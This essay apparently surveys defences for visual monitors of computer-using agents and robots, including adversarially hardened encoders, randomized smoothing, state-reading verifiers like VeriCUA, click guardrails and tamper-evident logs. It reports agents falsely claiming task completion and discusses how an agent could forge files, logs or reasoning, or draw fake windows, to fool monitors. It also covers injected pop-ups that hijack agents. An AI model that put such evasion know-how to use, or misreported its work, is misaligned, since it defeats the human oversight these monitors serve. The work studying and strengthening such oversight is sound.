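Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss on the training pictures as low as possible. Adversarial training does the same, but on the worst version of each picture that an adversary could make within a set limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

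min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ *S*} *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *S* is the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner maximum is the search for an adversarial image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images found. The program takes a batch of pictures, searches for a harmful change to each one, and updates the weights using the altered pictures with their correct answers. It then has to search again for the next batch, because the weights have moved. With *k* search steps per picture, training takes roughly *k* + 1 times as much computation.

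If the loss were low for every change in *S*, no allowed change could mislead the network. But nobody can check every change, so a low loss on the images found suggests that the network is robust but doesn't prove it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attacks. They also found that resisting such attacks requires a considerably larger network than classifying ordinary pictures does.

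A linear model that separates good screens from bad ones shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered screens. An adversary who can change every pixel value by up to ε can raise a value's average on one kind of screen and lower it on the other. If the two averages differ by less than 2ε, the adversary can erase or reverse the difference, so adversarial training tends to give that value no weight. With a limit of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, the model tends to ignore differences smaller than 16 steps. Ordinary training would use them, because thousands of weak signals can add up to a reliable verdict when nobody has altered the screen.

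The loss can be large. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used adversarial training on two of the older networks in their driving study and tested them on shadowed traffic signs, which the training had not included.

| Network | Ordinary signs, before → after | Shadowed signs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95% → 74% | 56% → 69% |
| ViT-small | 96% → 68% | 23% → 60% |

YOLOv5-cls lost 21 points of accuracy on ordinary signs and gained 13 on shadowed ones, so it would make fewer errors overall only if more than 21 / (21 + 13), or 62%, of the signs were shadowed. For ViT-small the threshold is 43%. Hardening a monitor might still be worthwhile when attacks are much rarer, since missing one diverted payment can do more harm than raising many false alarms. But the developer should know how many errors the protection adds on ordinary inputs.

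### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Many open vision-language models process pictures with CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions. A developer can harden the encoder alone and put it back into the larger model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares several encoders inside an open model, LLaVA, using 500 pictures from each of four question sets. One set contains questions about text in the picture. The altered pictures come from the paper's strongest attack, which can change each colour value by at most 8 steps.

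| Encoder | All questions: ordinary | All questions: altered | Text questions: ordinary | Text questions: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE (CLIP, hardened afterwards) | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP (CLIP, hardened afterwards) | 46.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (adversarial training from the start) | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 16.4% |

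FARE and Sim-CLIP have to stay close to the original CLIP so that the language model can still use their output. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size but was trained adversarially throughout, on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to work with it. By the break-even calculation, AdvXLCLIP-L makes fewer errors than CLIP once about 9% of pictures are altered, compared with 30% for FARE.

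Adversarially training the rest of the model as well raised AdvXLCLIP-L's score on altered pictures to 30.2% but lowered its score on ordinary ones to 49.4%. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training lowered the score on ordinary pictures from 54.5% to 36.5% and left the score on altered pictures at zero. A developer therefore has to adversarially train the encoder before the rest of the model.

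These are real improvements, but even the best model answers fewer than a third of the questions correctly under attack. I would not rely on a monitor that inaccurate. LLaVA is also small and several years old, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current commercial model would do.

The text questions matter most for a monitor that reads payment screens. FARE scored 28% lower than CLIP on them, compared with 7% lower on a set of general-knowledge questions. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found a likely reason for the larger drop on text. They replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one at a time with the hardened layers from FARE. On one collection of photographs, replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy on altered pictures from 0% to 55%, and adding the next attention layer raised it to 81%. The hardened first layer favours coarse patterns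 and suppresses fine ones, which make up small type as well as much adversarial noise.

Hardening an encoder also requires access to its weights. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) lists this as a limitation. Customers who rent a closed model as a monitor can't harden its encoder themselves, so they depend on whatever hardening the provider has done.

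### Changes outside the training set

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes in *S*. The simplest way for a change to fall outside *S* is to be too large. Nie and colleagues hardened LLaVA with a method called R-Adapt⁺, which doesn't change the model's weights. It blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed signal, learned from 2,000 adversarial images, near the start of the encoder. They then attacked the model with changes of up to 16 steps.

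| Limit during training | Correct answers, ordinary pictures | Correct answers, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 22.6% |
| 4 steps | 100% | 36.3% |
| 8 steps | 98.7% | 61.9% |
| 16 steps | 98.3% | 79.4% |

Training on changes a quarter as large as the real ones brought only a small part of the benefit.

A limit on how much each pixel can change covers faint noise over the whole picture, but not a sticker on a table, which changes a small area a lot. For robots, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trains the encoder on such patches instead. The training pulls the encoder's output for a patched picture towards its output for the clean one, and restarts the patch from time to time so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one particular patch.

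Hardened encoders can also overfit to the pictures they trained on. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) attributes part of this to training on bare class labels such as "dog", and uses full captions instead. For a screen monitor, the training pictures should probably include screenshots, since an encoder hardened on animal photographs has trained on few forms or tables.

### Voting over noisy copies

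Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training can't. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the model for its verdict on each copy.
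3. Return the most common verdict, or no verdict if its lead is too small to trust.
4. Use the counts to estimate *p*_A, the probability of the most common verdict on a noisy copy, and *p*_B, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, take a low estimate of *p*_A and a high one of *p*_B.
5. Certify the radius

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. No change smaller than *R* can alter the majority verdict, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

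The proof rests on the fact that moving a picture slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Suppose there are only two verdicts. Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier most sensitive to a shift of size *d* is one with a flat boundary directly across the shift. Even for that classifier, the original verdict keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ),

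which stays above one half as long as *d* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). This is the formula for *R* with *p*_B = 1 − *p*_A. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to a large network as well as a small one.

Take σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1. Then

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

A 1920 × 1080 colour screenshot has 6,220,800 values, and the square root of that number is about 2,494. If a change of size 0.64, the certified radius, is spread evenly over the screenshot, it moves each value by 0.64 / 2,494 of the full range, or about 0.07 of one brightness step. Nobody could save such a change, because screenshots store whole steps. A change of the same size could instead move 100 values by 16 steps each, or a single value by 163 steps. An attack that moves every value by 8 steps has a size of about 78, roughly 120 times the certified radius.

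The certified radius grows slowly as more noisy copies are added. Even if all 100 copies got the same verdict, the radius certified with 99.9% confidence would be 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies, it would be about 1.9. A change of that size, spread evenly across the screenshot, would shift each value by only a fifth of a step.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 100,000 copies per picture.

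| Radius | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

They point out that a higher-resolution photograph can tolerate more noise because its subject covers more pixels. This doesn't help with small type on a large display, where a digit may still be only 12 pixels tall.

### What the certificate covers

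The certificate guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, so a wrong verdict can also be certified, which is the same stability trap found in the tests of visual judges. A monitor could earn a certificate for wrong verdicts by accident if the noise made an account number unreadable and the monitor answered "no alarm" whenever it saw nothing suspicious. The certificate is therefore useful only if the developer has also measured how often the monitor misses misbehavior on noisy screens.

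An adversary may also be able to make the vote so close that the smoothed classifier returns no verdict. With 100 copies per picture, Cohen's classifier returned no verdict on 12% of even ordinary photographs. A monitor that treats "no verdict" as "no alarm" would miss such attacks, so monitors should hold the action for review when there is no verdict.

Smoothing needs a fixed set of answers, but a vision-language model writes sentences. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a second model sort each answer into a category, such as harmful or harmless, and then counting the answers in each category. A monitor that answers only "alarm" or "no alarm" doesn't need the second model. In the paper's tests on a version of LLaVA, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. On four data-centre graphics processors, 100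 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. At 100 copies per screen, a run of 100 screens would take a little under five minutes, which is acceptable for a high-stakes payment.

They add noise only to the picture, so the certificate doesn't cover changes to the accompanying text. A false line in the agent's log could still change the monitor's verdict.

### Cleaning the picture

Input cleaning changes the picture before the monitor reads it, for instance by compressing or blurring it, to try to destroy any adversarial pattern. It needs no retraining, so it can also be used with a rented model.

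How well cleaning an image protects the model depends on the pattern used to deceive it. Nie and colleagues found that a mild blur alone raised CLIP's accuracy on altered pictures from 0% to 57.5% on one collection, but only to 16.8% on a collection of satellite images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried four kinds of cleaning on shadowed traffic signs, and most made the results worse.

| Cleaning method | Change on shadowed signs, YOLOv5-cls | Change on shadowed signs, ViT-small |
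|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | −11.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Fewer brightness levels | −1.0 point | +2.3 points |
| Random cropping and resizing | −25.4 points | −14.5 points |
| Evening out the contrast | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

A shadow is a broad, smooth change. Compression leaves it in place and removes fine detail that the network needed to read the sign.

Adding random noise worked better in experiments by Malik and colleagues. It raised an ordinary CLIP-based model's performance on altered pictures from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and only slightly reduced its performance on ordinary ones. The noise also raised the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original pictures from 0.53 to 0.71. The adversarial pattern had pushed the picture into an unstable region, and the noise moved it part of the way back. The noise still helped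 against an attacker who expected it and averaged over it, but the researchers don't claim that it would help against one with full knowledge of the defence.

Warning the model in words helped much less. An ordinary model told that the picture might be altered, or certainly was, improved only marginally under the strongest attack. A similar warning had worked well against false robot logs, probably because a judge can ignore a false log and look at the frames, whereas a model with an altered picture has nothing else to look at.

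### Asking several models

Several monitors can look at the same picture, with an alarm if any of them objects. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *m* of bad screens, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Both miss with probability

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If each monitor misses 20% of bad screens (*m* = 20%), the pair misses 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when ρ = 0.5, and 20% when their errors are identical. If their false alarms are independent, the pair also raises nearly twice as many as either monitor alone, and the developer has to deal with the extra ones even if the second monitor catches nothing new.

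Adversarial images tend to raise ρ because an image made to fool one model can also fool others. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested adversarial patches made for one vision-language model on three others, and found that they transferred better between models than between image datasets. Two monitors whose errors look nearly independent on ordinary screens can therefore still fail together on an altered one, so the developer also has to measure how much their errors overlap on altered images.

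MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest running a vision-language model alongside a car's older networks. But the attacks in their study targeted the older networks. An attacker who knew about both kinds of model would look for a change that misled both, which is usually harder than misleading one but may still be possible.

A screen monitor might sensibly combine an ordinary model that reads small type well with a model that has a hardened encoder. A faint change to the image would then have to get past the hardened model, and the ordinary model would catch wrong digits that the hardened one blurs. I know of no test of this combination on screenshots.

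### Testing by someone who knows the defence

Many defences have looked strong only because their testers used attacks made for undefended models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Each was supposed to withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

Attackers usually find an adversarial image by calculating the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel value to increase the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made this calculation fail, for example through random steps or rounding, but didn't remove the errors themselves. Once Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part. Four had 0% accuracy, including one that cleaned the picture first. The adversarial training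 of Mądry and colleagues didn't depend on hiding the gradient, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the original result.

The episode is old, but its warning signs still help in reading new results. An attack that knows the model should do at least as well as one that doesn't. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, and a much higher limit should let an attack succeed much more often. The averages Nie and colleagues report over 16 image datasets fit that last expectation poorly. The table shows accuracy under one standard attack.

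| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Limit of 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (CLIP, hardened afterwards) | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 48.4% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 53.5% |

Quadrupling the limit lowered TeCoA's score by 0.3 points and FARE's by 0.8. The encoders may be that stable, or the attack may have been too weak to find the harmful changes. Malik and colleagues saw LLaVA with FARE fall from 48.5% to 30.9% at a limit of 4 steps. The tasks differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but I would treat the attacked scores in the table as upper bounds. The finding that R-Adapt⁺ loses little on ordinary pictures is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the attack.

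Testing has improved since 2018. *PDA* (2026), a defence that randomly paraphrases and splits up the question, is tested against an attacker who accounts for that randomness. Attackers have also adapted. One of the attacks in *VALD* (2026), a paper on detecting altered images, includes cropping in its search so that the altered image withstands common defences.

Testing a defence against attackers who know about it is right even if the monitored agent knows less than they do, because the test shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If a defence fails once someone knows about it, the developer has to keep it secret and can't use the monitor's verdicts for training, because training could find the same weakness.

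### False windows in plain view

These methods deal with small changes that don't alter the right answer. But an agent or a website could draw a whole window containing the text "Payment sent to the correct account". If the window covers 400 × 200 pixels and changes each colour value by half the full range, the change has a size of about 245, which is 380 times the certified radius in the example.

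A wider guarantee wouldn't solve this. Turning a 3 into an 8 in an account number in small black type changes about ten pixels from white to black. That shifts 30 colour values by their full range, a change of size √30 ≈ 5.5. A useful monitor has to give the two screens different verdicts, so it can't have a certified radius above 2.7 around both. A guarantee wide enough to cover the false window would require the monitor to ignore such changes to the account number.

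The monitor also reads the window correctly, and a hardened encoder would read the same words. The words are false because of who drew them, which the pixels may not show.

*The Perception Gap*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found the same weakness in published defences. It compares nine defences for vision-language models against seven types of attack on what a computer-using agent sees, and none fully addresses misleading text or deceptive interfaces. The survey also finds that the defences are much weaker when used in agents, because screens differ from the pictures used to develop the defences and the attackers have different aims. It describes these mismatches as fixable.

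Experiments show that malicious content on a screen can deceive AI agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a study in which agents clicked on adversarial pop-ups 86% of the time, although a person would have recognised and dismissed them. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help. *VPI-Bench*, a set of 306 tests with malicious instructions displayed on web pages, deceived computer-using agents in up to 51% of cases on some platforms and browser agents in up to 100%. Existing defences helped only a little. A monitor may run on the same kind of model, so it could have the same weakness even though it doesn't have to click on anything.

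Training on deceptive interfaces helps somewhat. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 1,407 test scenarios and trained web agents with a method that penalised some mistakes more than others. They also condensed the agents' failures into written guidance. Together these steps cut the agents' susceptibility by 53.8% without hurting their ordinary work. An agent that used to fall for 50 of 100 deceptive elements would still fall for about 23, and a new kind of deception might succeed more often, as with any defence that learns from examples. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) concludes that no single layer of defence is likely to handle corrupted input fully. In the case of the payment window, the monitor also needs a record of the transfer that the agent couldn't have created.

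## Checking the picture against evidence the agent does not control

Suppose an agent corrects a sentence in a report and then closes the editor without saving. The last screenshot shows the corrected text, but the file on disk still has the old text. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving. Such a run fails even though every frame looks correct.

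A better image model can't fix this. Write *s* for the state of the computer, meaning its files, databases and settings, and *f*(*s*) for the picture it produces. If the saved and unsaved states look the same, then

*f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂),

and a monitor that receives only the picture has to treat them alike. Suppose 10% of the runs that end on a certain screen have an unsaved file. If the monitor accepts that screen, it passes all of these failures, and if it rejects the screen, it also rejects the 90% that succeeded. A sharper picture leaves it with the same choice.

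Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) make this argument about spreadsheets in *StateAct*. A cell can show the same total whether it holds a formula or a typed number, but a program that opens the workbook can tell the two apart. They expect no advantage from reading the file when the task is to lay out a poster, because the picture is what matters.

### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

VeriCUA, developed at Google and the University of Hong Kong, decides after a run ends whether a computer-using agent did its task. It can examine a recording of the run and, where the developer allows it, the machine itself. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe five main steps, which would work like this for an agent that had to save a note on a phone:

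1. **Inspect the environment.** The verifier looks up which apps are installed and which folders and databases they use. Without this step, it might search for the note in the wrong place.
2. **Write requirements.** It turns the instruction into small conditions, such as that the note exists and that it contains the requested text. The folder found in the first step is only a place to look, so the verifier doesn't add it as a condition.
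3. **Choose checks.** It can read a file, query a database or take a new screenshot, and it picks each check according to what is still unsettled. It can't change anything on the machine.
4. **Separate evidence of state from the agent's claims.** The software around the model labels every finding by its source. A file read, or a frame captured after the action, counts as evidence of state. The agent's message that it has finished is only a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't satisfy a requirement. The software also rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.
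5. **Decide or abstain.** One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but it takes two separate checks to refute one. The run passes if every mandatory requirement is confirmed and fails if any is refuted. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

Fixed rules turn the findings into the verdict, so a persuasive final message from the agent can't tip the balance by itself.

### How well it worked

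Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a visual judge, which saw the instruction and the final screenshot and gave a one-word answer, and with scripts that a model wrote for each task to inspect the machine. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Test | False acceptances, visual judge | False acceptances, script | False acceptances, VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
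| OSWorld (desktop software) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The false acceptance rates count an abstention as a rejection, so abstaining often lowers a verifier's rate. But VeriCUA wasn't simply stricter than the visual judge, since it passed more of the successful runs on AndroidWorld (88% against 70%), the same share on ScienceBoard (60%), and slightly fewer on OSWorld (71% against 75%).

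The AndroidWorld rate is based on only three false acceptances among about 40 failed runs. The researchers concluded that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were actually successes that the benchmark's checker had marked as failures. The visual judge also had very little evidence to work from. When Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on recordings, against judges that saw several frames, its lead was smaller. On the largest set of recordings, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, and the best of those judges was right 83.7% of the time.

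The results don't support crediting the whole improvement to reading files. On AndroidWorld, the researchers also ran VeriCUA with access to the phone's screen but not to stored data. It still made only three false acceptances, but it decided just 45% of cases instead of 82%. In this test, reading stored data let VeriCUA decide cases on which it would otherwise have abstained. The script could read the whole machine and still accepted about as many failures as the visual judge. VeriCUA's low false acceptance rate is probably due in large part to its rules for weighing evidence and its freedom to abstain.

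VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completing a task. In one case, an agent that was asked to record one video recorded three clips and reported success. The visual judge and the script both accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

The study tested VeriCUA on ordinary benchmark agents and reports no test with an agent that altered records to mislead the verifier. VeriCUA counts a file on the agent's own machine as evidence of state, but an agent that can write that file can also write a false one. The results show that VeriCUA catches mistakes and overoptimistic reports, but not how well it would handle forged records.

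### Knowing what to look for

A verifier can have access to the right evidence and still not look at it. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on desktop runs in which an agent might do something harmful during an ordinary task. Two verifiers built to check task completion, including the one from *Interactive Reward Agent*, had detection F1 scores of 39 and 29 out of 100 with the same underlying model, although both could inspect the machine. A judge that looked only at the screenshots scored 69.

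The tool-using verifiers had started checking before they worked out what could go wrong. SCOUT, the researchers' own verifier, first lists the risks of the particular task in a separate request with no tools available. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning at this stage, because the agent's claims may be wrong. It inspects the machine only after it has written the list. In one run, an agent changed file permissions, and the screenshots didn't show which files were affected. SCOUT found that every user could now read hidden password databases. SCOUT scored 75 overall, and 53 when the researchers merged the two stages. Each tool-using verifier judged its own fresh set of runs, so differences between the runs could explain part of the gap in scores.

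A verifier can also read the right file without knowing what it should contain. *StateAct* includes a final check that reads the saved result without seeing the agent's account of its work. The check caught a calendar import in which only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of these to faults that a check for missing or misplaced output could have caught. In most of the others, the saved values were wrong and the check had misread the source material in the same way as the agent.

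The invoice example has the same problem. The bank's record shows which account received the money, but not whether that account belongs to the supplier. If the monitor takes the supplier's account number from the same forged invoice that misled the agent, the two numbers will match and the monitor will approve the payment. The monitor needs the correct number from somewhere else, such as a supplier list the agent can't edit.

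### A guardrail for single clicks

VeriCUA examines the machine after the run, which may be too late to stop a payment. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks each click before it takes effect. An agent's picture of the screen can differ from the real screen, so the agent may click something it didn't mean to.

The guardrail runs outside the agent and has two channels. The image channel crops the screenshot around the click and compares it with reference pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The text channel compares the agent's written reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. The guardrail blocks the click if the image more closely matches the restricted buttons or the reasoning more closely matches the dangerous actions.

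The main test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, which gave 1,040 cases. With both channels, the guardrail blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. The image channel alone blocked 83.1% of the wrong clicks and allowed the same share of correct ones.

In a test of 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as "Send", which look the same whether or not the message is harmless, the text channel caught all of the dangerous clicks and the image channel caught none. In a third test, based on 13 scenarios from a safety benchmark, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful clicks and allowed four of the six safe ones. The researchers point out that only one of the seven harmful clicks involved a mismatch between what the agent intended and what it clicked. The guardrail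 blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

The check is fast enough, at about 14 milliseconds per click, but false alarms are an obstacle. If the guardrail had an independent 11.2% chance of blocking each correct click, it would have a 91% chance of interrupting a run of 20 correct clicks at least once.

The two channels also deserve different amounts of trust. The agent writes the reasoning that the text channel reads, so an agent that wanted to hide its purpose could describe the click as routine. In Liu and colleagues' dangerous examples, the reasoning stated the intent openly, and the researchers did not model inputs made to fool the classifier. The text channel is therefore better at catching an agent that is confused or hijacked than one that conceals what it is doing.

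### Who can write each record

Few records are completely independent of the agent, so it helps to rank them by who can write them, from the least trustworthy to the most.

| Record | Who can write it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages and reasoning | The agent, freely | Finding out what it says it did, and where to look |
| Files on the agent's machine | The agent, wherever it has permission, and other programs | Catching unsaved work and honest mistakes |
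| System logs | The operating system, unless the agent gains control of it | Showing which files and programs a step really touched |
| Captures made outside the agent's reach | The monitor's own equipment, or another organisation | Checking an agent that may be hiding something |

Not every log belongs in the third row. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, which makes it no better as evidence than any other file on the machine.

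Stronger logs come from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program. *AgentSight* (2025) uses small monitoring programs inside the kernel to observe agents' interactions with the system and the network. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), the trajectory reports only the tool call, while the system record shows everything that happened within that step. But *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another kernel-based monitor, assumes that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. That assumption may not hold if a developer gives the agent full administrator rights.

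In the last row, the developer moves the record off the agent's machine or takes it from another system. For a payment, the bank's transaction history is a good choice if the monitor fetches it with its own login and not through the agent's browser. Screenshots have to be captured directly from the display. Liu and colleagues note that an audit trail containing only the picture the agent's software passed on can look consistent even when that picture was wrong.

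Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, place the log in a store the agent can't modify. The software around the model writes each entry, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A hash chain then makes later changes detectable. Each entry *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* turns any data into a short code and makes it impractical to find other data with the same code. If someone edits the third entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A reviewer who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will notice. Without such a copy, someone who can rewrite the entire log can also compute a new and consistent chain. Nor does a chain help if an entry was false when the software wrote it, or if an action went through a route that nobody logged.

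In 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault, checking only the log of tool calls caught 16.7% of the faults, while checking the full record caught 98.3%. Neither method raised a false alarm. The researchers planted the kinds of fault that the record was designed to expose, so a developer should expect to catch a smaller share of faults with it in practice.

### When two monitors miss the same cases

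If two monitors each miss 20% of bad cases, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This follows from the formula *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*) in the discussion of using several models. The table adds two measured correlations to the three cases in that discussion.

| Correlation between misses | Cases both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
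| 0.26 (a judge of the trajectory and a judge of the environment) | 8% |
| 0.39 (average pair of language models) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (they fail on the same cases) | 20% |

The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. For *k* judges with average correlation ρ, a standard formula puts the number of equivalent independent votes at

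*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many such judges a developer adds. The questions were in text, so the figure may differ for visual monitors, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

Giving a monitor different evidence can help more than giving it a different model. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares two judges that use the same model. One read the trajectory, including the agent's final message. The other inspected the environment after the run and never saw the trajectory. Of 127 confirmed harms, both judges caught 66, the environment judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. These counts give a correlation of 0.26 between the two judges'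 misses.

The trajectory judge and the environment judge missed different things. In one run, an agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, and the trajectory showed only an ordinary edit. In others, the agent followed a hostile instruction but left no lasting change for the environment judge to find. The environment judge also couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A developer can fix this problem by taking a snapshot before the run, as Sun and colleagues did on AndroidWorld.

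The result was weaker than the average on the 61 harms from OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The correlation there was about 0.5, and the two judges together caught 77% of the harms, compared with 67% for the trajectory judge alone. False alarms on harmless runs rose from 6 to 15 out of 86.

Giving one judge both the trajectory and the environment made it less thorough. On the same 150 runs, it gathered evidence an average of 7.4 times per run, compared with 18.5 for the judge that saw only the environment. It caught 69% of the OS-Harm cases, fewer than the separate judges caught together. Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the verdicts separate and looking more closely when they disagree.

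The measured correlation between two monitors can also rise once an agent tries to deceive them. If the agent can write both the screen and the file, one false story can mislead both monitors. If the second monitor instead reads the bank's record, the agent would have to falsify that record too.

### Cost and privacy

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run. Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to grading runs than to interactive use. The environment judge of Setia and colleagues took about 90 seconds and cost about 51 cents per run with one model. With another, it took nearly two and a half minutes and cost 4 cents. It would be practical to run a fast check on every click and a slow one only before actions that can't be undone, while the application holds the payment.

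These checks also require engineering work. *OpenComputer* (2026) pairs every supported application with its own verification program, which developers presumably have to update when the application changes. The environment must also still exist when the check runs. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the original device or test environment while it is still live. A company that deletes the environment at the end of each run to save money loses this evidence.

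Shah and Kathrotia put the storage needed for a thousand text log entries at about half a megabyte, compared with hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for the corresponding full screenshots. Writing an entry typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Legal and policy documents encourage more logging. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, as *NovaFabric* (2026) notes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks those who deploy agents to protect their logs against tampering. But a more complete log can do more damage if it leaks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and personal data it retrieved, which makes the log a target.

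A developer can protect some text fields by storing only a keyed fingerprint of each, which lets the monitor check whether two account numbers match without keeping either one. That doesn't work for screenshots, because a reviewer has to see them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant region or blacking out personal details first. But someone has to decide in advance what is relevant, and a picture cropped to the "Pay" button won't show that the wrong mailbox was open beside it.

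### Robots leave fewer records

When a robot puts a glass on a table, no file records where the glass is. Sun and colleagues note that live access helps only in environments that developers can instrument, and a kitchen is harder to instrument than a phone emulator. The re-rendering fix for the wrong-drawer robot worked because the simulator had an exact record of every object, which a real room lacks.

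The robot produces its own logs, which record things like motor positions and whether the gripper closed. These are useful, but they describe the robot, not the glass. The execution-log study also found that a false line in such a log could make a judge abandon a correct reading of the video.

A developer therefore has to add the independent record. If a second camera looks from the same side as the first, the robot's arm will hide the glass from both at once, so they will tend to miss the same events. A camera on the opposite side would help, and so might a scale under the shelf or a contact sensor on the drawer. A scale can't tell one glass from another of the same weight, but it still works when the arm blocks the view. The readings should go straight to the monitor, because the robot's controller could change any that pass through it.
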